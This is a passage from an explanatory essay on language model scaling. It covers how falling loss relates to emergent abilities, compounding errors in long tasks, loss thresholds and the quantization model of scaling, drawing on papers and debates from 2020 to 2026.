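For his main comparison, nostalgebraist used BERT-Large, a 2018 Google model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. Developers usually fine-tuned BERT, meaning they trained it further on examples of one task. On most of the tasks in the GPT-3 paper, a fine-tuned BERT did about as well as GPT-3 did with examples in its prompt. GPT-3 beat it on only four of the eight language tests in SuperGLUE. He argued that if such a small model could do this, either GPT-3 was far more capable than its scores suggested or the extra size had added hardly any intelligence.

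He thought few-shot scores could not settle which, because they depend both on whether the model can do a task and on whether it can tell from the prompt which task the tester wants. A language model only continues the text, so unlike a hungry mouse in a maze, it has no reason to show what it knows. In experiments by another writer, janus, GPT-3 often did not translate at all when asked to translate French without examples. It sorted lists of five numbers correctly 28 percent of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English, 50 percent with ten solved examples, and 76 percent when the prompt imitated a programming manual. That last prompt contained no more information about how to sort. The 48-point spread, for one model with one loss, is larger than many of the gains in the GPT-3 paper.

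The BERT comparison is weaker evidence about loss than it looks. BERT learns by filling in hidden words with text visible on both sides, so its loss isn't comparable with GPT-3's, and the comparison is about size instead. SuperGLUE also consists of tasks that a small model can learn with training, and such tests can't reveal an ability that only a large model has. Each BERT result also needed its own training run, often on hundreds or thousands of examples. A single GPT-3 switched between tasks when the prompt changed, and fewer than eight examples per task were enough for it to beat BERT's overall SuperGLUE score. A user without training data could therefore use GPT-3 where they couldn't use BERT.

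In November 2021 nostalgebraist published the essay as an unfinished draft, with corrections. He withdrew the statement that no one knew what GPT models could do under a fairer test, because a method called P-tuning, which trains the prompt, had already made them competitive with BERT models of similar size. He had also called GPT-3's arithmetic the only sudden improvement he knew of, and now added that BIG-Bench, a new collection of tests, had shown others at around 100 billion parameters. The corrections weaken his claim that abilities always grow gradually. Neither they nor janus's main objection, that small gains per step multiply over a long task, settles the fourth step.

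Nostalgebraist barely noticed each upgrade of the bot and could not name one new thing it had learned. It just went longer before writing something absurd. Gwern measured the same improvement in poems. He read 50 to 100 by GPT-2 to find one worth keeping, and about five by GPT-3. Nostalgebraist thought the count missed the point because the remaining failures were as senseless as ever. But cutting the number of rejects per good poem by a factor of ten or more is a large gain in reliability.

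### Whether there is a human level of loss

*The Scaling Hypothesis* gives two estimates of how well people predict text, which can serve as reference points on the loss curve. The first is about 0.7 bits per character, within the range of 0.6 to 1.3 that the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 by having people guess upcoming letters. The second is a loss of 0.86, about half of GPT-3's, which Gwern calculated would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to reach. He argued that nobody could deny that a model understood if it predicted every string as well as a person does.

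These two estimates can't both be right. If GPT-3's tokens average four characters, its loss of 1.73 nats per token is 0.62 bits per character, which is already below 0.7. The second estimate is weaker. It rests mostly on comparing GPT-3's perplexity on LAMBADA, which was 3.0 without examples and 1.92 with them, to OpenAI's unsourced claim that people score between 1 and 2. Halving a perplexity isn't the same as halving a loss, and LAMBADA includes only passages whose last word people had guessed correctly. Gwern warned that the extrapolation was irresponsible.

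In the first experiment of *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 participants went through random web pages one token at a time, guessing each token before seeing it. They were right on 29 percent of 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time on the same text. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 percent.

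Counting first guesses ignores the rest of a person's beliefs, so a second experiment estimated human perplexity. Nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens, but people can say how much likelier one token is than another. Because probabilities add up to one, these ratios are enough:

probability of the true token = 1 / (sum over all tokens of how likely each is relative to the true one)

Suppose only three tokens are possible, and a player thinks one wrong token is twice as likely as the true one and the other equally likely. Relative to the true token, the likelihoods add up to 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the player gave the true token a probability of 1/4. The researchers used a small GPT-2 model to propose the wrong tokens, so that players compared the true token only with plausible alternatives, and weighted the answers to correct for this choice. The 54 players had a higher perplexity than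 the small GPT-2.

The second result is less certain than the first. It covers only 120 passages, players could choose among 11 probabilities, and some found the scoring confusing. A person who answers 99 percent too readily gets a very high perplexity even if they understand the text well. Unfamiliar tokens also lowered people's scores in the first experiment. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably but did not close.

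So models passed the human average on web text at about the level of the smallest GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent story. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all of them, including rare names and the habits of thousands of authors. A model can beat people on such tokens by enough to offset doing worse on the ones that need thought. Gwern's argument required a model to match people on *every* string, and an average over strings can't show that, so no point on the loss curve marks human ability.

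### Which forecasts had held up by late 2026

Most of the 2026 Claude models each used less than about 320 times GPT-3's training compute, and models of this generation do expert work in programming and mathematics. If such work required a human-level loss, and Gwern's second estimate of that loss were right, these models would have needed thousands of times more compute.

His broader forecast was mostly right. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) he expected scaling to keep producing new abilities, video and music generation to follow text, and perhaps a sudden advance in automated proof. All of this has happened. He also expected large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, which he has since called his most important mistake. In his 2025 notes he still listed as unproven his prediction that scale would bring robustness to adversarial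 inputs. He tied none of these forecasts to a particular loss, so they support his confidence in scaling but don't show that anyone can predict abilities from a loss curve. His pessimism on that point has held up, since Yudkowsky was still making the same complaint about OpenAI's chart in late 2026.

Nostalgebraist's boldest forecast failed. He wrote that larger models would not be smart in any way GPT-2 was not, and would remain weak at abstract reasoning, from which "little will come." AI systems have since proved long-open conjectures in mathematics. Later evidence also counts against the idea of the last sliver. The loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code was still falling measurably in 2026, so the models had not reached the floor when these abilities appeared.

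His view that models improve gradually held up better. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found that overall scores rose fairly smoothly with scale, while individual tasks were harder to predict. The GPT-3 results show roughly the same pattern, which is consistent with both writers' accounts, since nostalgebraist was describing the average and Gwern the exceptions. Nostalgebraist was also partly right about what prediction alone lacked. He compared a language model to the part of his own mind that babbles, and thought that reasoning also needs a critic that can reject a line of thought and start again. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to check and revise their work before answering. But the same network both babbles and criticizes, which he had not expected of this kind of model.

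This training still makes the fourth step hard to judge. The models that refuted his forecast had lower losses than GPT-3, but they had also been through post-training that GPT-3 never had, so we can't tell from their success how much the lower loss and the post-training each contributed. In the GPT-3 family, which had no post-training, a fall in loss of about half a nat brought steady gains on most tests, the ability to do arithmetic, and the ability to switch tasks on request.

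## Arithmetic and long tasks, where small gains per step add up

GPT-3's arithmetic is one of many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed dozens of them and made "emergent" the standard word for them. One of its main examples is a BIG-Bench test that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. The smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, although their training compute differed by several orders of magnitude, and then scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern but needed 68 billion parameters and about five times as much compute. Sums with four or five digits needed the full GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters.

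The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models scored near chance, while a version of Google's later PaLM model with only 62 billion parameters scored above it. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and design changes, such as splitting numbers into single digits, may explain the difference.

They also measured the loss on the correct answers for six tasks on which LaMDA improved suddenly. The loss was already falling among the small models, whose scores were no better than chance, so these models were improving in a way the scores didn't show.

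### How a steady fall in loss becomes a jump in accuracy

Suppose an answer is n tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model picks tokens at random according to its probabilities, its chance of success is the product of the probabilities of the n correct tokens, which follows directly from the loss:

success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ = e^(−n × L)

If a model's average loss per token on a ten-token answer falls from 0.3 to 0.1 nats, its success rate rises from 5 to 37 percent, although the typical probability of each correct token rises only from 74 to 90 percent.

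| Loss per answer token | One token right | 10 tokens all right | 100 tokens all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74% | 5% | practically never |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.03 | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An answer ten times as long needs one-tenth the loss for the same success rate. This is one reason models might learn three-digit sums before five-digit ones, even without a sudden internal change. It also explains why plotting accuracy against loss instead of model size, as Finnveden did with the GPT-3 results, wouldn't necessarily straighten the arithmetic curve.

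L is the average loss on the answer's tokens, not the test loss on ordinary text. If L for a ten-token answer fell from 1.9 to 1.3, the answer would become about 400 times as likely, but the better model would still get it right only about twice in a million attempts. The multiplication matters most when a model already predicts each token of the answer well.

For a single question with one acceptable answer, the formula is exact. Errors don't have to be independent, because each token's probability is already conditional on the earlier tokens being right. Applied to the average loss over a whole test, the formula is only an approximation. Suppose half of the ten-token questions have a loss of zero and the other half have a loss of 0.6 per token. The formula gives 5 percent for the average loss of 0.3, but the model gets just over half of the questions right. A test with a wide range of difficulty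 can therefore improve much more gradually than the table suggests.

### Scoring the same answers with partial credit

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that this kind of arithmetic, together with small test sets, could account for many of the reported jumps. They had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. They scored the same outputs by accuracy, which gave credit only for a perfect answer, and by token edit distance, which counted the tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. When answers had four or five digits, accuracy jumped at the largest model, but edit distance improved steadily with model size.

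They also wrote many more test problems, because a small test can miss rare successes. On the larger test, even the smallest models did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published BIG-Bench results. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labeled by hand, more than 92 percent appeared under two metrics. One of them, exact string match, gives credit only for a perfect answer. The other, multiple choice grade, gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise, so a small change in probability can turn a wrong answer into a right one, as with Lima and Cusco. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which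 measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared. The 92 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it also depends on how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics.

In their last set of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks suddenly seemed able to reconstruct images. They got a similar jump from networks that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when every character in a series was right. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump by itself, but not that every reported jump arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues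 say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. They warned that exact matching can make gradual improvement look like emergence, but they considered this an incomplete explanation because three tasks still showed jumps under metrics that give partial credit. Two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, compare word sequences in an answer with those in a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that these metrics can also change sharply, which weakens that evidence. BLEU normally counts matching sequences of up to four words, so it can give a perfect three-word answer a score of zero.

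The loss measurements give a stronger reason for doubt. On the three tasks where LaMDA had to write out an answer, the loss began to fall faster at about the model size where accuracy jumped. Multiplying probabilities can't explain why the loss fell faster. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, likewise concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

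Edit distance is also an odd way to grade a sum. If each digit is a token and the correct answer is 1,234, then 9,234 and 1,235 have the same edit distance from it. A falling edit distance shows that a model is getting closer to the correct string, but its answers may not be getting closer to the correct number.

### A hundred steps in a row

The same multiplication applies to tasks with many steps. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, janus imagined a task of 100 tokens in which any serious mistake causes failure. A model that gets each token acceptably right 90 percent of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 percent it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, 90 percent of the time. In experiments with collaborators, janus had found that larger models were much better at solving math problems in several steps, while their accuracy at solving them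 in one step rose more smoothly.

Nostalgebraist hadn't considered this argument and accepted much of it, but asked why the quality of ordinary writing then improves so smoothly, since writing also takes many steps. He answered that an odd word rarely ruins a text and that even small models choose acceptable words nearly all the time. Compounding produces a jump only while a model's accuracy per step on a task rises from roughly 90 to 99.9 percent. He added that compounding might explain why arithmetic improved so suddenly even when GPT-3 answered without writing out steps. A network passes its input through a series of layers, and if it needs several of them to work out a sum, an error in any one could spoil the result.

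The example assumes that every step has the same chance of failing, regardless of what happened before, and that the model can't undo a mistake. The second assumption was nearly true of GPT-3, which couldn't delete a token it had written and tended to continue as if its errors were correct. But if a model errs on 1 percent of steps and fixes nine in ten of those errors before they do any harm, its effective error rate is 0.1 percent, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent.

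### How far a model can go before it fails

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the calculation around and asked how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below a given level. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps H at which overall success has fallen to s follows from p^H = s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50 percent, this gives about 7 steps at 90 percent accuracy per step, 69 steps at 99 percent and 693 steps at 99.9 percent. Each improvement makes the feasible task about ten times longer, but progress would seem to slow on a test of single steps, where accuracy would rise by nine points and then by less than one.

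Since −ln(p) is the loss on one step, the formula gives a task length of 0.69 divided by that loss, so halving the loss per step doubles the length. The length grows exponentially over time only if the loss per step keeps falling at a constant percentage rate, so the "exponential improvements" that Sinha and colleagues describe depend on that condition.

If the loss on each step shrinks in the same proportion as the total test loss, the fall from 1.9 to 1.3 would make feasible tasks only 46 percent longer. But a step with one right answer has no entropy floor, so its loss may shrink more like the removable part of the total. If the total has a floor of 1.0, the removable part falls from 0.9 to 0.3, and feasible tasks become three times as long. Neither calculation is a forecast, because the average loss can fall while the loss on the important steps hardly changes.

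To measure how well models carry out long tasks, Sinha and colleagues designed one that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. Each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, first without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, so a single-turn test would not have shown most of the benefit of size. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, although even the best model's accuracy fell below 50 percent within 15 turns.

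The models' accuracy also fell as the task went on, contrary to the formula's assumption. This was partly because the text grew longer. To look for another cause, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors this record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and one might expect it of a system trained to continue text in the way it began. Larger models handled long, correct records better but remained vulnerable to records full of mistakes.

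Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem. They stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They could also complete far more steps in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not chain even four additions, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed more than 100. GPT-5 did best in the 2025 tests, reaching 2,176 steps with at least 80 percent accuracy, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 432. The difference between V3 and R1 came from post-training and the extra text R1 writes before it answers, not from a lower pretraining loss.

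Asking models to check themselves was less effective. Telling Gemma3 models to recheck the total each turn raised their accuracy at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited and sometimes made new errors while checking.

### Checking every step

Voting on every step can overcome compounding if the right answer is the most common one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs one at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes just over a million moves. Their system gives each move to a fresh copy of the model, which sees only what it needs for that move, and repeats the question until one answer is k votes ahead. If a single attempt is right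 with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong attempts agree with each other, the vote is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 90 percent and a lead of three votes, this probability is 99.86 percent. Janus's 100-step task would then succeed 87 percent of the time instead of once in 38,000 attempts, and each step would take fewer than four attempts on average. Meyerson and colleagues completed the million moves without an error, and found that fairly small models without reasoning training were good enough. But they had to define the individual steps in advance, which is often the hard part of real work.

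Voting fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested several models on a puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap places. Most moves were almost free of errors, but OpenAI's o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time, so more votes only confirmed the wrong answer. In a version with 168 moves, o4-mini never succeeded when it took each move in isolation, and voting raised its success rate to 16 percent. Success rose to 56 percent when Pushkin and Abbé had the model work out eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, so that it could notice contradictions caused by a bad move, and combined predictions that started from neighboring positions. Average accuracy per step would not have revealed the problem, because a single move that a model always gets wrong ruins the whole solution.

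In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit code. The model had to call simple tools 196 times in sequence and copy four large numbers correctly from each call to the next. Through one provider, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes (62 percent) were right. If the model were 99 percent accurate at each step, about 14 percent would be right.

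Pai and Xian conclude that compounding errors are not a fundamental barrier, but compounding errors would also give their result if the model were right on 99.75 percent of steps. Another 71 runs never produced a code, though some of these were development runs that the researchers had stopped. If all 71 counted as failures, the success rate would be 20 percent, or about 99.2 percent per step. The clearer finding is that success collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. The model's weights, and therefore its loss on any fixed text, were the same in both cases.

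### Failure rates on real work

Software projects don't divide neatly into equal steps, but the time a person needs for a project can stand in for the number of steps. METR measured how often AI systems complete software and research tasks, and how long people need for the same tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord found that a constant risk of failure for each minute of human working time fits METR's data about as well as the curve METR had used. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A system that completes one-hour tasks half the time would reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 20 minutes or less, and 99 percent only on tasks of less than a minute. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent.

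People's success rates fell more slowly than this as tasks got longer. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the data may combine people of different ability.

He later changed his mind about the machines, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that their risk of failure probably falls as they get further into a task. That would make long tasks more achievable than the constant rate implies. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that success rates at different task lengths can't show whether the risk falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90 percent chance of success per hour, and half are hard, with a 30 percent chance. Average success is 60 percent for one-hour tasks and 45 percent for two-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, the two-hour figure would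 be 60 percent squared, or 36 percent. The risk therefore seems to decline with time, although it is constant within each task.

Zhao also ran four experiments with two open reasoning models. When the prompt asked for twice as many steps, the models became less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of data in the prompt. So a step can become harder just because it belongs to a longer task, and a model's accuracy on short tasks may overstate how it will do on long ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI systems for long tasks, treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline but not an established law. It describes outcomes as bimodal, with runs either going well or going badly off course.

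### Whether a smooth cause makes the jump less real

Often the user needs the whole answer to be right. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number can go to a stranger, and one false step makes a proof invalid. Accuracy is the natural metric for such work, and a smooth improvement in edit distance doesn't make the earlier models any more useful. Schaeffer and colleagues write that the best metric arguably depends on what people prefer. Their argument is about whether the model itself changed suddenly, but its usefulness may still have done so.

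Other work is still useful when it contains small mistakes. A translation with one awkward word in a hundred is worth having, and a programmer can correct a small mistake in a long piece of code. Partial credit is closer to what the user experiences here, and the gain in value is also gradual.

When only complete success counts, a model becomes much more valuable at a lower per-step accuracy if users can easily check its results. Users of the same model can therefore reasonably disagree about whether an improvement was revolutionary. Someone who can automatically test each result of janus's 100-step task needs fewer than three attempts on average once the model reaches 99 percent accuracy per step. Someone who can't test the results may find even 99.9 percent too low, because one job in ten would contain an unnoticed error.

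The loss on individual steps falls smoothly, so a developer who measures it can see a model getting closer to an ability while its success rate is still zero. But Wei and colleagues could not predict from their loss measurements how large a model would need to be for an ability to appear. To predict this for a long task, a developer would also need to know how many steps the task takes, which steps are hard for the model, and how often the model catches its own mistakes.

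## Loss thresholds, and why a smooth curve can hide sudden learning

Arithmetic appeared at different sizes in the GPT-3 and LaMDA families, so size is a poor guide to when a model will gain an ability. Du, Zeng and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University proposed using loss instead in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They asked whether a small model trained for a long time can do the same things as a large model trained briefly, if their losses are equal.

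### Equal loss, equal scores

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch, using the same text mix, tokenizer and design. The text was four parts English to one part Chinese, and most of the English came from web pages. Three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and the researchers tested them about every 43 billion tokens. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The main comparison for these 28 used only finished models. This is a useful check because developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, and a half-trained model hasn't been through that stage.

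The loss in these experiments is training loss, but it should be close to the loss on unseen text because more than 93 percent of the documents appeared only once in training.

The 12 tests covered trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams and math word problems, with one English and one Chinese test of each kind. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve when Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, but followed different curves on most tests when scores were plotted against compute. A small model could therefore match a large one if it trained on enough text to reach the same loss.

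Results from two families of models from other developers mostly fit the same pattern. For LLaMA, Meta's family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, the researchers read losses and scores off the charts in Meta's paper. Most points fell on one curve of score against loss, but during the first tenth of its training the largest model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. Meta may have smoothed its curves, which would distort the early points most. The researchers found no such exception in Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI.

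The result has held up since. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Mayilvahanan and others, which found that models trained on the same data and with equal loss had equal abilities, even when they differed in design, training settings or tokenizer. Models trained on different data can have similar losses and very different abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on the match between loss and ability to compare network designs with little compute, using models with as few as 4 million parameters.

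### The threshold at 2.2

Scores on eight of the 12 tests improved from the start of training. The other four were the exams (MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval) and the math word problems (GSM8K and a Chinese translation of it). On these, all three large models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, and then began to improve. The 28 smaller models never got clearly above chance on any of the four.

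The scores started to climb gradually once loss fell below 2.2, so the curve bends there rather than jumping. Extrapolating from the models above 2.2 would have predicted no progress, but the trend became visible once a few models were below it.

Du and colleagues think scores on the four tests started rising later because those tests are harder. RACE, the English reading test, also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, but the answers are in a passage the model can read. RACE scores rose from the outset, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that models that hadn't reached the threshold just hadn't learned how to answer a multiple-choice question.

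The researchers also checked whether the bend came from the choice of metric, as Schaeffer and colleagues had argued for other jumps. They rescored the two exams by the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the bend remained. They then used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. This score was already improving while the loss was above the threshold, but that improvement didn't show any knowledge of the subject. With four options, a model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5, because it scores 0 when A is right and 2 when it isn't. A model that gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75 without knowing any more about the questions. The models did better than this only after their loss had fallen below the threshold.

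This is good evidence that the bend on the exams is real. The evidence is weaker for the math problems, which the researchers scored only by whether the final answer was right. Each problem takes several steps to solve, so small gains in accuracy on each step could produce a similar bend. The threshold shared by four tests is also less remarkable than it seems, since two of the tests contain the same problems in different languages.

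Du and colleagues use the threshold to redefine emergence. In their definition, an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss don't have it and models with lower pretraining loss do. If L is the loss and η the threshold, then

score above chance = 0 when L ≥ η

score above chance = f(L) when L < η

where f(L) rises as the loss falls. This accounts for the older observation that abilities appear at a certain model size. If several models train on the same number of tokens, the larger ones have lower losses, and one particular size will be the first to get below η. If they all train on more text, a smaller model will get there. The definition doesn't require a jump, and read literally it would cover an ability that grows slowly and predictably from zero.

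### Why other developers can't use the same number

The 2.2 threshold applies to one mix of English and Chinese text and one 65,000-token tokenizer. Du and colleagues warn that the losses of models trained on different text are not directly comparable. Suppose their tokens average 4.0 bytes and another developer's average 3.2. If both developers' models predict the same text equally well, a loss of 2.2 for the first is equivalent to 2.2 × 3.2 / 4.0 = 1.76 for the second. A fall from 1.9 to 1.3 would then cross the threshold, even though both numbers are below 2.2. If the other developer measured loss on computer code, which is more predictable than web pages, the equivalent threshold would probably be even lower.

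The threshold does not imply that there are others at lower losses, and Du and colleagues say there is no guarantee that new ones will appear in larger models. It also applies only to base models, since post-training can raise scores on MMLU and GSM8K.

The general idea seems to hold outside their own models. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes small networks of several sizes that learned an artificial memory task. The larger networks needed fewer training examples to acquire each ability, but all sizes acquired it at about the same loss, except that a network labeled "tiny" gained one ability at a slightly higher loss.

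### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A benchmark's average score can stay flat while scores on groups of its questions change a lot. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) compared 56 models on the 14,042 questions in MMLU. It sorted the questions by how well the weaker models did on them, divided them into ten equal groups, and tracked how each group's score changed with training compute. The score depended on the probability a model gave the correct option, so it could register small improvements.

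On the hardest questions, models first got worse with more compute and then got better. On the easiest ones they got better, then worse, then better again. The two trends roughly canceled out for a long time. The average started to rise sharply at about the point where the easy questions began their second improvement, because from then on both groups were improving. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers:

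| Model | Easy half | Hard half | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| Second | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| Third | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Largest | 60% | 30% | 45% |

A model can get worse at a hard question because it has learned to handle part of it. One MMLU question asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is "cold to hot without external energy", and the weaker models gave it an average probability of only 18 percent, less than the 25 percent it would get from guessing evenly. They gave 29 percent to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct if "doesn't" were removed from the question.

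Wu and Lo's explanation for the easy questions is less convincing. They compare the dip in the middle to double descent, in which networks start to fit the noise in their training data too closely as they grow, then stop as they grow further. But language models see most of their training text only once, and Du and colleagues point out that they usually fit it too loosely.

The sorting may also cause some of the pattern. One question in the easiest group asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The correct answer was option A, 90 percent. The weaker models gave it an average probability of 44 percent, and gave progressively less to B, C and D. They may have learned something about the answer, but a bias toward the first option or the largest number would have the same effect. If some questions count as easy only because such a bias happens to favor the right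 answer, scores on them will drop when models lose the bias.

If cancellation also happened in the models that Du and colleagues trained, those models were already changing above a loss of 2.2, and the threshold only marks where the average score began to move. Du and colleagues' continuous metrics can't rule this out, because those were also averages over all the questions. Wu and Lo's data can't settle it either, because they plotted scores against compute rather than loss and used models from many developers.

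Wu and Lo also used the pattern to make forecasts. They divided the questions into three groups by difficulty. Using only models below the turning point, they fitted one curve to the easiest group and another to the hardest, then averaged the two curves. This predicted the later rise well on the three datasets they tried. However, they located the turning point from the complete accuracy chart, which nobody has in advance.

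### The same model trained hundreds of times

Because training is expensive, developers usually train only one model of each size. But each run depends partly on chance, because a number called the random seed determines the network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times with different seeds and found that the seed can determine whether a model acquires an ability.

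In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, with runs that had learned to add longer numbers in one and runs that had not in the other. The share of successful runs rose fairly gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

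Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent at five increasing model sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size might see three failures followed by two successes, and conclude that only models of the fourth size or larger can learn the skill. Another developer using different random seeds might see the first success at the second size. Each would report a sudden new ability, although the chance of learning it rose by 20 percentage points at every step.

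The jumps in this account are real for each model, which either can or can't do the task. To check that strict grading hadn't produced the clusters, Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which changes smoothly as a model improves, and they still found two clusters. They did find a minimum size for highly successful runs, which first appeared at three layers or, in a separate series, at two attention heads per layer. But success became the usual result only in larger models.

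Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it. They took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then trained each model further on news articles mixed with MMLU practice questions, and repeated this 80 times with different random values. When practice questions made up 10 percent of the mix, the smaller model's runs split into two clusters. One cluster scored close to zero because its runs didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25 percent, the level of guessing. All runs of the larger model scored around 25 percent or higher. Chance therefore mostly affected whether the model relearned the answer format, which is a modest ability, and resetting two layers is not the same as training from scratch.

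The training losses of the 80 runs had a single peak, as ordinary random variation would produce, rather than two clusters. Runs with nearly the same loss on the same kind of data could therefore differ completely on one task. This can be consistent with the finding that equal loss means equal scores, because most of the tests in that study had thousands of questions and drew on many skills, so luck with any one skill would have had little effect on the total. For a single skill that a model is only just able to learn, the loss may indicate only the odds of success.

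### How many sudden steps make a smooth curve

The loss curve can be smooth even if models learn individual skills suddenly, as long as there are enough skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that predicting text depends on a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a network either has or hasn't learned each one.

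Imagine that one of these skills is reading Roman numerals, and that it matters for one token in 5,000. Before the model learns it, the correct token gets a probability of about 0.7 percent, which is a loss of 5 nats, and the model's most likely token is always wrong. Afterward the correct token gets 99 percent, a loss of 0.01. The loss on these tokens has fallen by about 5 nats, so the average over all text falls by

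5 / 5,000 = 0.001 nats

If a model suddenly learned Roman numerals, its accuracy on a test of them would go from 0 to 100 percent, but its overall test loss might fall only from 1.600 to 1.599. On a chart ten centimeters tall covering losses from 1.9 to 1.3, that drop would be less than 0.2 millimeters high. If every skill were learned this suddenly and lowered the loss by the same amount, the fall from 1.9 to 1.3 would consist of 600 sudden steps and still look smooth.

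In the full model, some skills matter much more often than others. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th most common skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to

k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. They also assume that networks learn the most common skills first, that each token depends on at most one skill, and that learning a skill always lowers the loss on its tokens from the same value b to the same value a. The average loss after n skills is then a, plus (b − a) times the combined frequency of all the skills the network hasn't learned yet. For a power law, that combined frequency is roughly proportional to n^−α, so

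loss − a ∝ n^−α

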